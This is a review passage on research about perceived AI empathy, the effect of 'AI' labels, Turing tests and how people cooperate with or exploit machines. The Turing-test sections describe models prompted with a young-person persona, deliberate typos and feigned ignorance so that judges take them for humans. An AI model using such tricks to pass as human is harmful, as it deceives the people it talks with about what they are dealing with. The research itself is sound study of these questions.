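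### Machines that stay ahead

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) seems to contradict these findings. In four experiments, 556 people read short accounts of good and bad experiences and compared a reply by ChatGPT with one by a person. The human writers were either the five most compassionate of ten online participants or volunteers trained to answer a crisis line. ChatGPT's replies got higher ratings for compassion in every experiment, even from readers who knew who had written each reply.

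ChatGPT's lead shrank by more than half when readers knew who had written each reply. On a five-point scale, its lead over the selected online writers fell from 0.65 points to 0.27, and its lead over the crisis-line volunteers fell from 0.83 to 0.38. Readers also had to pick the better reply in each pair. In the crisis-line experiment, they picked ChatGPT's 74% of the time without author labels and 62% with them.

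These results match Rubin and colleagues' finding that labeling a reply as AI-written lowers its ratings. They also show that good writing can more than offset the drop. Rubin and colleagues could not test this because all the replies in their study came from AI.

The psychologist Mark Thornton, interviewed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, offers one explanation for the quality of the writing. A model learns from countless people's attempts to comfort each other, and he thinks this averages out their individual mistakes. He compares it to a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, where the average is closer to the true weight than most guesses.

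The first break-up experiment found no significant effect of the labels, which seems to be better evidence that labels don't matter, though they may have been easy to miss. Festor and colleagues excluded the 31% of participants who misremembered their instructions, but some of the others may have forgotten the label while reading and guessed correctly at the end.

The researchers also required a p-value below 0.01, rather than the usual 0.05, so the label's effect on overall quality (p = 0.038) did not count as significant. Across four ratings for each kind of advice, the human label had the higher average in all eight comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.22 points. These comparisons are not independent, since the same people gave all four ratings, but the pattern looks more like a small effect than no effect.

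In the second experiment, which used clearer labels, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations and of emotional empathy by 0.21. Festor and colleagues describe the evidence for a bias against AI as limited, but these figures are close to the 0.27 for medical advice. Their choice of texts may also have kept the effect small, since an AI label may lower ratings less when the text doesn't sound like a machine. They used the 50 pieces of advice of each kind that earlier readers had found most human, and GPT-4 had been told to seem human when it wrote its pieces.

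### Choosing a person but rating the machine higher

In most of these experiments, people couldn't choose who wrote the reply they got. Wenger and colleagues let people choose and always told them the truth about the source. In the first three of their four studies, participants imagined a series of situations, such as the father's death described earlier. For each one, they drew a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI", read it and rated it.

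In the first two studies, undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies and GPT-4o wrote the AI replies. The third study used different situations, half of them happy, and took its replies from research by Ovsyannikova and colleagues. Its human replies were of higher quality, and some came from crisis responders.

In the fourth study, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives for which they would appreciate empathy, one good and one bad from each of three areas: work, relationships and personal goals. For each situation, they said whether they would prefer a reply from a human or an AI. They knew that two of their stories would get real replies from the sources they had chosen.

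For each person, the researchers then randomly picked one story for which the person had chosen a human and one for which they had chosen AI. A different online participant wrote each person's human reply, and GPT-4o wrote the AI replies. About eight hours after the first part began, the researchers started inviting people back to read and rate the replies, and 140 returned. Those who had chosen the same source every time got only one reply.

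| Study | Share of choices that went to humans | People who mostly chose humans | People who mostly chose AI | AI's lead in the ratings (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations, online adults | 57.1% | 61% | 25% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined situations, students | 57.8% | 69% | 16% | 0.83 |
| 3. Imagined situations, better human replies | 62.1% | 72% | 11% | 0.18 |
| 4. Participants' own experiences | 58.4% | 48% | 26% | 0.26 |

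The last column shows AI's lead for empathy, except in Study 1, where it combines all six ratings. AI's lead for making people feel heard was similar in the other three studies. Wenger and colleagues call this pattern the "AI empathy choice paradox".

The preference for humans is consistent but mild. A rate of 57.1% means choosing a human in 11 or 12 of 20 situations, and in the fourth study slightly fewer than half of the participants chose humans most of the time. The true preference could be stronger than these rates, because people given two decks of cards may alternate between them out of curiosity, which would pull the rate toward 50%.

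People can choose to hear from a human yet rate the AI's replies higher because they choose based on what they expect from each source, then rate what they received. In the fourth study, participants made all their choices before seeing any replies, so they could not have known that they would like the AI's better.

People may also want something from a human that the main ratings don't measure. Wenger and colleagues separately asked participants whether they felt connected to the responder and whether the reply felt authentic. AI replies did not reliably outperform good human replies on these two questions.

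Participants rated only the replies they had chosen. This could exaggerate AI's lead if people chose AI for practical problems and a person for more painful ones, which are harder to answer well. Some people might avoid AI altogether, but this matters less because nearly everyone in the first three studies chose it at least once.

Rubin and colleagues measured the preference differently, by offering people a choice between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a human. According to Nautilus, a science magazine, 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the human, and the other 60% wanted the chatbot's reply right away. People give up little by choosing a two-year wait on a screen, especially if they don't much want the chatbot's reply, so the figure is better evidence of what they prefer than of how long they would really wait.

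The people who preferred to wait explained that they were looking for real understanding, shared feelings and genuine concern. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that some people chose to wait for a human to read their story, even without getting a reply. The quality of the writing can't explain that choice, because they had no reply to read.

### Why the label lowers ratings

People may dislike AI in general, think a machine makes no effort, or doubt that it cares. These explanations predict different results, so the experiments can partly distinguish between them.

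A general dislike of AI can't be the whole explanation, because it should lower every rating by about the same amount. People found medical advice equally easy to understand under all three labels, and the label hardly mattered for replies that emphasised understanding. Doubts about the machine's feelings can't be the whole explanation either, because the AI label lowered the rated reliability of medical advice as much as its empathy. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, the label lowered trust by 0.36 points, empathy by 0.30 and quality by 0.19. Patients have reason to worry about mistakes in medical advice, so doubts about accuracy probably add to the penalty there.

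The explanation based on effort comes mainly from the psychologist Anat Perry, who worked on Rubin and colleagues' studies. Her paper *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (2026) describes experiments that varied how much effort went into telling a story and responding to it. The effort that people thought a human had made strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they perceived.

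In all four of Wenger and colleagues' studies, participants thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, by 0.23 to 0.78 points on a five-point scale. If they meant this literally, a lack of effort by the AI can't be why they preferred humans. But they may have looked at the length and detail of a reply and answered as if a person had written it.

Effort also seemed to matter less when it came from a machine. In the second study, each additional point of perceived effort was associated with 1.00 more points of empathy for human replies and 0.59 for AI replies. These are correlations, and people may see more effort in a reply simply because they like it. Still, they fit the idea that effort means more from someone who could have spent it on something else.

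Perry's explanation also implies that a human reply should lose value if AI helped to write it. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected such help rated a reply labeled human as less empathic. Since the suspicion was not randomly assigned, the reply itself may have caused both the suspicion and the lower rating. A bland message can seem machine-made and also be less comforting. In a smaller sample, Zhao did not find that suspicion mattered significantly more for replies labeled human than for those labeled AI.

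The label "human + AI" on the medical advice is stronger evidence, because Reis and colleagues assigned it at random. Readers did not rate the advice more highly because a doctor was involved, even though a doctor who revises a machine's draft may still care about the patient. Some may have thought the doctor had left the important part to the machine, and others may have reacted to the word "AI".

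Readers' doubt that a machine cares or shares feelings best explains the results for the three kinds of empathy. In their last experiment, Ovsyannikova and colleagues labelled every reply truthfully, and readers still rated ChatGPT as more caring than the crisis-line volunteers (3.24 against 2.69). This seems to contradict the explanation, but the questions were about what the reply expressed, such as concern or an offer of support, and readers can find a lot of care in a message without believing that its author cares.

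### When the AI label helps

People can also find it a relief to believe that a machine has no feelings. In Raveendhran and Foulk's first experiment, 600 people imagined arriving late for work at a university bookshop because of a traffic jam. They heard a recording of their supervisor being rude about it, then wrote about the encounter to either a coworker or an AI system. Everyone then heard the same recorded message of support and rated how they felt on a five-point scale.

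| Feeling after the message | Label "AI" | Label "coworker" |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of being judged by the supporter | 3.00 | 3.45 |
| Anxiety | 3.19 | 3.73 |
| Stress | 2.97 | 3.39 |
| Negative emotions in general | 2.80 | 3.06 |

All four differences were significant. A second experiment with 1,099 people got similar results for a stranger at a support hotline, so the coworker's familiarity was not the cause. Raveendhran and Foulk's explanation is that people don't expect a machine to look down on them, just as they don't expect it to care.

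Rubin and colleagues' participants, by contrast, felt better when they thought a person had replied. This may be because the situations differed. An employee who has just been in trouble with the boss has reason to worry about what a third person will think, while someone who picks an emotional experience to share may have no such worry. The bookshop experiments also date from 2021, when few people had used a chatbot that could hold a good conversation.

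In a third experiment, from 2023, people described a real unpleasant encounter and got live support from a human or an AI. Those who got AI support again feared judgment less and felt better, but this time the replies differed as well as the source.

Low expectations can also help in another way. In three further experiments, people said that AI exceeded their expectations of its empathy more than human supporters did, and this was associated with seeing the support as more effective. This resembles the contrast effect in the previous section, where a travel bot did best when people expected it to be like a toddler. The AI label may therefore lower ratings because people doubt that the machine cares, but also raise them because the reply is better than expected. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiments, any such surprise did not cancel the penalty, and ChatGPT's lead shrank when readers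 knew the replies came from an AI.

### Whether the source belongs in a judgment of empathy

Reis and colleagues call the penalty an anti-AI bias and want researchers to look for ways to counter it. The argument for this view is that identical words contain the same understanding and advice, so a reader who marks them down because of the label is no longer judging the words. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, ask how AI's expressions of empathy make recipients feel, and argue that AI can express empathy without some human biases, such as the tendency to feel more empathy for those close to us than for strangers.

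Perry thinks the penalty reflects something real. According to *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), genuine human empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment. When a friend gives up an evening to listen to your troubles, you learn that you matter to her and that she will probably help you again. A chatbot gives up nothing and would answer anyone, so its sympathy is not a sign that you matter to it. On this view, someone who finds out that AI wrote a friend's condolence letter is right to think less of the letter, because it is now weaker evidence of the friend's concern.

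The experiments don't fit this argument perfectly. The supposed writer was usually a stranger the participant would never meet, so the reply predicted almost nothing about future support. The human label raised the ratings anyway. People may apply to strangers a habit that makes sense with friends, which would make the penalty partly a bias. Or they may value another person's attention for its own sake, as those who waited just to be read seem to have done. A chatbot's reply also predicts something about future help, since the chatbot will probably be available at two in the morning, when a friend may not be.

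Rubin and colleagues found that people felt better when they believed a human had answered. This is a problem for judging a reply by how its recipient feels, because the recipient's belief about the source affects that feeling even when the belief is false.

Researchers from both sides of this dispute agree on the main findings. In their joint 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, Ong, Goldenberg, Inzlicht and Perry conclude that people rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, rate a text lower when they think AI wrote it, and still prefer human empathy. The remaining dispute is over whether people should let the source affect their judgment, which more ratings can't settle.

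Whether a label saying that a machine wrote a reply should change people's judgment depends on what they are judging. The label should not affect whether they think the reply recognises someone's guilt, because that is a question about the text. But it is most of the evidence about whether anyone cares, which is a question about the sender. "How empathic was this reply?" can refer to either the text or the sender, so a label effect on that question does not by itself show that people judged the words unfairly. Medical reliability falls in between, because patients who can't check advice have some reason to consider where it came from.

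All the human replies in these experiments came from strangers. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that he might accept less skilful empathy from someone he knows well, such as a best friend. If Perry is right, the penalty should be largest when the alternative is a message from a friend. Researchers could test this by attributing the same message to an AI, a stranger or a close friend.

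## What a Turing test measures about social skill

In the label experiments, researchers told participants who the supposed author was. In a *Turing test*, participants talk to a partner and judge for themselves whether it is a person or a machine, and researchers count how often they mistake a machine for a person. That count depends partly on how well the machine keeps up a conversation with a suspicious stranger, which seems like a social skill, and partly on how the stranger expects people and machines to behave.

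### One partner or two

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. He began with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with a woman and a man who pretends to be her, then decides which is the woman. Turing asked whether judges would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that became standard, the judge talks to a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human.

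Turing also wrote that by about 2000, an average judge would correctly identify the machine no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Some later writers treated this figure as the test's pass mark, but Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, point out that it was only a forecast.

Many researchers use a simpler two-party test, in which the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is a person or a machine. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a test of this kind with 500 people and five-minute conversations. Judges judged GPT-4 to be a person 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50% and the 1960s program ELIZA 22%.

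Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, which the researchers counted as a pass because it did not differ significantly from the 50% expected from guessing. But the judges recognised real people as human only 67% of the time, though this was significantly more often than they called GPT-4 human. Across all their verdicts, the judges did therefore distinguish people from GPT-4, although their verdicts on GPT-4 alone were no better than guesses.

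In a two-party test, judges compare their partner with their own idea of how people write, and they may badly misjudge how many of the partners are machines. A judge who suspects that every partner is a machine will reject people and models alike. A three-party test avoids this problem by giving the judge a person and a model to compare. The judge knows that exactly one of them is human and has to choose which. If judges choose the model half the time, they can't tell it from the people it competes with.

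### The same model with and without a persona

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human competitor. The judge chatted with a human and an AI on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human and gave a reason. The table shows how often judges chose the AI as the human in the 1,023 games.

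| AI competitor | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Inattentive judges could also produce a win rate near 50%, but the judges in this experiment usually recognised ELIZA. GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than 50% of its games in both groups, so judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. In a later experiment, every game lasted 15 minutes and conversations were nearly three times as long. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 and won 59% of its games, while Llama won 56% and ELIZA won 17%.

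All the language models received written instructions, called a *prompt*, to convince the judge that they were human. The prompt included recent news and details such as how much the participants were paid. The persona version also told the model to act like a young, fairly introverted person who knew about internet culture and used slang. The researchers chose this version after trying five prompts on seven models.

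These few extra instructions doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, presumably without changing how well it understood people. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how. Working out what impression to make on an audience is a considerable part of social skill, and the researchers did much of it for the model.

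Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a model without any would fail by identifying itself as an AI. This is a good defence of the claim that these systems passed, but the win rate measures the model and its prompt together, so a different prompt could make the same model look much better or worse. The human competitors were given no such instructions, and the researchers suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

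### What judges ask and what convinces them

Turing imagined judges asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry. Judges made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether their partner was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A game could fall into more than one category.

The judges' most common reasons concerned writing style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%), such as a partner who kept avoiding questions. Others said only that one partner felt right. Judges apparently no longer expect to identify a machine by its stupidity, so they look for awkwardness instead.

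A mistake can make a chat partner seem more human. Suppose a judge believes that 30 in 100 people would make a typing error during a short chat, but only 3 in 100 machines would. If the judge is right, an error is ten times as likely from a person, which makes it good evidence that the partner is human. The belief stops being true when someone tells the machine to make errors, as Jones and Bergen did in their 2024 test. This trick is much older than language models. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes an early contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, in which a program fooled a judge with calculated typing errors.

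Judges also took ignorance as a sign that a partner was human. One judge in the three-party test chose a partner as the human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know". Verdicts based on a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate, so the expectation that an AI would know more was often correct. The 2024 prompt had included an instruction for GPT-4 not to know too much, especially about languages and maths.

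Judges also expect machines to be polite. Some who chose ELIZA as the human said it was sarcastic, or that an AI would not be so rude, though ELIZA wasn't designed to be either. The program benefited from not resembling a modern chatbot, which differs from the usual ELIZA effect.

These expectations can contradict each other. In the 2024 test, judges' top reasons for deciding that a partner was human included an informal tone, but their top reasons for deciding that it was a machine included being too informal. The expectations may also go out of date. Judges who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time in 2024, but such questions were among the least effective in the later three-party test. The two tests had different designs, so these results are not directly comparable.

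In the three-party test, judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been more skilled in other ways. The students were better judges than the online workers, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus lunch spots and current slang. However, the students did better with nearly every strategy, not just these questions. Even so, most of them judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be the human instead of their fellow student.

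Local knowledge did not help judges much in Finland either. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for a model. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. With so few games, the test could easily have missed a moderate ability to spot the model.

### What a pass shows

The main argument for the Turing test is that nobody can prepare all the answers in advance. A judge can change the subject, return to an earlier remark or press on a weak point, whereas the questions on a written exam are fixed. A model that passes has handled small talk and personal questions well enough to compete with a real person while the judge was trying to catch it out. Thorndike counted managing people as part of social intelligence, and persuading a sceptical judge that a model is human is one way of doing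 that.

Passing the test is weak evidence of what else the model can do for people. The typical conversation in the five-minute games had eight messages, and nobody in it needed comfort or had to settle a disagreement. Both partners were also trying to seem human, which doesn't require being good company.

*Learning to Play* (2026) also objects that the test requires deception and discourages highly intelligent behaviour, because a machine that does difficult sums instantly gives itself away. The test may discourage kindness in the same way. Suppose a judge tells both partners that her grandmother is in hospital. One writes three careful sentences and asks the judge how she is coping, and the other writes "oh no thats rough". The judge may find the first reply more comforting and still decide that the second came from the human.

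GPT-4o's results suggest that a low score on a Turing test doesn't mean people will find a model bad at comforting them. Wenger and colleagues found that people rated its replies to personal troubles as more empathic than human replies. Yet without a persona, it won only 21% of its games in the Turing test, about the same as ELIZA. The two studies used different versions of the model and different prompts.

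Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that many complaints about the test are unfair to Turing and stem largely from a reinterpretation by Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's creator. One such complaint is that the test encourages fooling people, which Gonçalves says a close reading of the 1950 paper does not support. Even if that is right about Turing's argument, a model in today's experiments still wins only when the judge falsely believes it is human.

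Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks can make a model fail but can't be enough for it to pass, because it has to seem more human than half of the people it is compared with. This is convincing about the ability to hold a conversation, since a model that kept losing track of what was said would not have passed by using slang alone. But if judges decide largely by style, they can choose a coherent model over a coherent person whose style seems less human to them.

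Judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time, so they must have been measuring something other than actual humanness. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a partner fits the judge's idea of a person, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI. In the terms used earlier, this is attributed humanness, which differs from attributed social skill and even more from demonstrated skill. The same cues can affect other judgments. *A moral Turing test* found that length, typos and words like "I" influenced both whether people thought an AI had written a moral argument and whether they agreed with it.

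### Differences that judges miss

Judges may fail to spot a model because its words are just like a person's, or because they overlook the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these explanations using *Strange Stories*, a test of theory of mind. People and models explained what a character was thinking or doing in short stories about topics such as irony, lies and misunderstandings. Each of 3,824 judges then saw two correct answers to the same question, one human and one AI, and had to pick out either the human's or the AI's.

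Using 12 features of the text, such as length, punctuation and typos, a simple statistical program could identify the source of GPT-4's answers with 98% accuracy and GPT-5's with 92.5%. So the differences were smaller in the newer model's answers, but still present.

People found them harder to use. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") is 0 when judges are guessing and rises as they get better at telling the two sources apart. When people had to find the AI's answer, their d′ was 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. When they had to find the human's, it was 1.10 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-5.

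One reason is that people still treated long answers as a sign of AI. Length had helped them identify GPT-4, but GPT-5's answers weren't longer than people's and differed mainly in having more punctuation and fewer typos. People who often used chatbots relied more on these newer clues, at least when they had to pick out the AI's answer. But Jones and Bergen found no evidence that frequent chatbot users were better judges in live conversation.

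GPT-5 was much better than people at judging its own generation's answers, with a d′ of about 2 in both tasks. GPT-4 had been a poor judge, and tended to choose the longer answer whichever one it had to find. But GPT-5's explanations matched its choices poorly. For example, they described greater detail as a sign of AI, when its choices showed the opposite. People's explanations matched their choices better, though far from perfectly, so the reasons judges give in a Turing test are only a rough guide to what convinced them.

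All the answers were correct, so the judges could not have identified the AI by a lack of social understanding. They recognized GPT-5 by its punctuation, even though it understood the stories. A model can therefore be easy to detect without being any worse at understanding people.

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave models 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The models had to pick the human in each pair by reading the transcripts, whereas the original judges had asked the questions themselves.

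| Judge | Correct overall | AI without a persona | AI with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| The original human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The transcripts evidently contained clues that the people had missed. The persona misled the models as well, so they may share some of people's assumptions about how a machine writes. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, was right 89% of the time, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. It identified ELIZA as a machine only 59% of the time, while the two models in the table always did. Hager and colleagues note that the best judges are newer than the models they were judging and may have been trained on similar text.

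Models are not always good at telling people from machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, nine models averaged 45% accuracy and people 73%. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that seven chatbots identified only three AI participants across 98 tests. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues made the test symmetrical by putting 17 people and 19 models in group chats of four, where everyone had to name the humans after three minutes. People's writing was still recognisable, but not reliably.

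### Imitating one particular person

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that short tests with strangers only show that a model can resemble people in general. Friends know how somebody jokes, what annoys them and what they did last summer. To use this knowledge, Wellyanto and colleagues designed a game in which the judge knows the person one of the partners is imitating. Both partners discuss a set problem with the judge, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

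The game is hard even without a machine. In ten groups of three people who knew each other well, judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not significantly better than guessing.

The researchers then used Gemini 1.5 Pro to imitate their lead author. They gave it access to 434,085 messages from his private conversations, along with a personality test, a description of his writing style and a short autobiography. His friends judged the conversations without knowing that an AI was involved. In 7 of 10 rounds, they chose the AI over another friend who was imitating him, and in 13 of 20, they chose the author himself over the AI. Neither result differs significantly from chance, so the study can't show that the AI was more convincing than a friend or less convincing than the author.

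The judges' comments are more informative than the scores. The AI picked up the author's style but overdid it, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times. It also missed things that depend on a relationship. When the author mentioned New Orleans, one friend recognised a reference to a bachelor party they had both attended. The AI saw the same exchange but did not respond to the reference. Another friend called his conversation partner incompetent and became suspicious when he got no reply, because the real author "would've pushed back".

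A stranger would have had no reason to notice either failure. Wellyanto and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI imitations did far better with strangers than with acquaintances. The prompt told the model to stay on topic, though, so the missing argument may not reflect a limit of the model.

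## How people behave toward a partner they believe is a machine

Unlike judges in a Turing test, most chatbot users know they are talking to a machine. This can change how they phrase things, how much they reveal and how hard they bargain. When it does, the model's task is different from a human partner's.

Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010), in *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, describe conversation as a joint activity. Someone giving a speech plans it alone, but in a conversation each turn depends on the one before, even in its wording. In a study they cite, researchers telephoned Dutch shops. Shopkeepers who heard the Dutch for "At what time does your shop close?" tended to answer "At 5 o'clock", while those who heard the question without "at" tended to answer "5 o'clock".

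Researchers who distrust ratings can instead measure a result, such as the price two bargainers agree on. Belief can still affect this result, because the person helps produce it and may act differently if they think their partner is a machine.

### Repeating the partner's words

If two people both call a seat a "sofa", when either could have said "couch", linguists say they have *aligned*. Branigan and colleagues discuss several reasons for this. Hearing a word makes it easier to recall, whoever said it. People also choose words they expect their partner to understand, and they may copy someone they like or want to please. If ease of recall were the only reason, people would align just as much with a supposed computer as with a supposed person.

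*The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments using typed and spoken dialogue. Participants took turns with a partner naming pictures and finding the picture the partner had described. Some believed the partner was a person and others believed it was a computer, but the partner's words always came from a script. Participants were more likely to repeat the partner's word for something when they thought the partner was a computer. They also repeated a computer's words more often when they believed it was less capable.

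People reused more words from the computer they believed was weaker, although a script supplied the words for both computers. They were apparently being cautious, since a computer can presumably process a word it has just used. This makes conversation easier for a weak system, because its users keep to its vocabulary. It could also mislead a researcher who took shared words as a sign of rapport into scoring the supposedly weaker computer higher.

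In speech experiments described in *Let's Talk about Dialogue*, people matched their word choice and grammar to a computer's about as much as to another person's. They also did so equally with a robotic voice and a more human-sounding one, although people in a preliminary study had rated the robotic voice as less competent. These results suggest that hearing a word or grammatical construction may be enough to make people reuse it.

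Language models are a further test because they are far more fluent than earlier computers. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) argues that people aligned more with computers because they believed computers were limited, and that the effect should weaken now that few people believe this of language models. It cites an analysis by Blevins (2026), in which users' words and style moved toward those of one company's models at about the rate seen between people. *Who Accommodates Whom?* raises the possibility that fluency might make little difference if people align with a computer because they class it as a non-human agent.

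Blevins's result favours the first view, but it comes from a comparison with collections of human conversations, which may differ in topic and purpose. A more convincing test would repeat the picture-naming experiment with the same script throughout, telling participants that their partner is a person, a basic computer or a current language model.

### A bot that loses its advantage

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds with either a person or a bot. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, not a language model. About half of the participants received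 true information about their partner and the rest received false information, so what people were told about their partner varied independently of who or what the partner was.

Participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with people. The bots' algorithm, S++, rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes persistent defection. This kept cooperation with bots steady, while cooperation between people declined over the game. But believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage.

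The label had no significant effect in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even when the researchers controlled for the partner's earlier moves. People therefore seem to have responded less generously to the same behaviour when they thought it came from a machine.

The label also affected the bot indirectly, because players defected more when they knew their partner was a bot. S++, the bot's algorithm, keeps adjusting its expected payoff, and the lower that gets, the less likely the bot is to attempt mutual cooperation. The extra defections lowered the expected payoff further. A researcher who scored only the bot's moves would probably have found it less cooperative when players knew it was a bot, although the same algorithm chose its moves in both conditions.

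The researchers told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot, but that people seemed to do better when they treated it like a human. These participants behaved much like those who hadn't received the advice.

### Trusting a machine and exploiting it

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to defect, or because they don't mind taking advantage of them. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested these two explanations in nine experiments with a total of 1,975 participants.

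In one of their games, the trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can give each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. Among second players, 79% expected a human partner to take the risk of cooperating, and 83% expected an AI to do so. They trusted the AI as much as the human but were far less likely to return its cooperation.

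| Game and decision | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken (if both defect, both get nothing) | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt (defecting against a cooperator costs points) | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game, last decision | 43% | 22% |

In the reciprocity game, the partner takes a risk for the player with nothing extra to gain. The player then decides whether to share the winnings equally or keep everything. Players who kept everything felt less guilty if the partner was an AI.

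People clearly cooperated less with the AI only where they could gain by exploiting it. The evidence is strongest for the second player in the trust game. The differences in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken were significant in one-sided tests, which count only a difference in the predicted direction, but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in two-sided tests. In later experiments, people still exploited the AI in the trust game, even when it earned money for an institution, but the effect in chicken was weaker.

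Taking money from a machine is not necessarily mean, since the machine has no use for it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) write in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that people may expect a machine to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. This attitude varies between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues found that Americans cooperated less with artificial agents than with people in two games, while Japanese participants cooperated equally with both.

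### When ChatGPT plays for a person

Exploiting a machine is harder to excuse if a person loses money as a result. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT make some decisions on behalf of participants, whose pay depended on the outcome. Of the 3,552 participants, 2,905 played five games and the others tried to recognise ChatGPT's decisions. In some versions, players made two choices in each game, one in case the other person decided for themselves and one in case ChatGPT decided on that person's behalf.

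| Decision | Other person decides | ChatGPT decides for them |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned to a trusting partner (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperate in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Pick the most popular of five planets, to match the partner | 69% | 60% |
| Amount offered to the partner (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
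| Smallest offer accepted (out of 10) | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All seven differences were significant, though several were small. Players were less generous even though a person would bear the cost, so the idea that money means nothing to a machine can't fully explain their behaviour. But making the two choices side by side may have encouraged people to treat the cases differently.

Unlike the players in Karpus and colleagues' experiments, these players also trusted the machine less. Their distrust was partly justified, because the early 2023 version of ChatGPT tended to return little in the trust game, although it always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Players received no feedback between games, so they must have relied on what they already believed. Those who had used ChatGPT before reacted no more favourably than those who hadn't.

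Some players did not know whether the other person or ChatGPT would decide. They behaved much as they did toward people, although they expected others to use ChatGPT often. If this holds in conversation, people may treat an unlabelled model better in a test than they would in ordinary use, where they know that it is a model.

### Expecting more from a model

Believing that a partner is a machine can also lead people to expect more of it. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a guessing game in groups of three. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to a target, two thirds of the average, wins £3. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed about 67. If everyone realises this and stays below 67, the target can't exceed about 44, and so on down to zero.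 A low guess is therefore a sign that a player expects the others to think several steps ahead.

The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The number who chose zero rose from 3 to 11. Six of those 11 said the models would be able to reason their way to zero, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize. These groups are too small to show how common either expectation is among users in general.

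The students always played against people first, so practice alone may explain why they guessed lower against the models. Without the one session in which the game against people was the very first task, the difference in average guesses shrank to about four points and was no longer significant.

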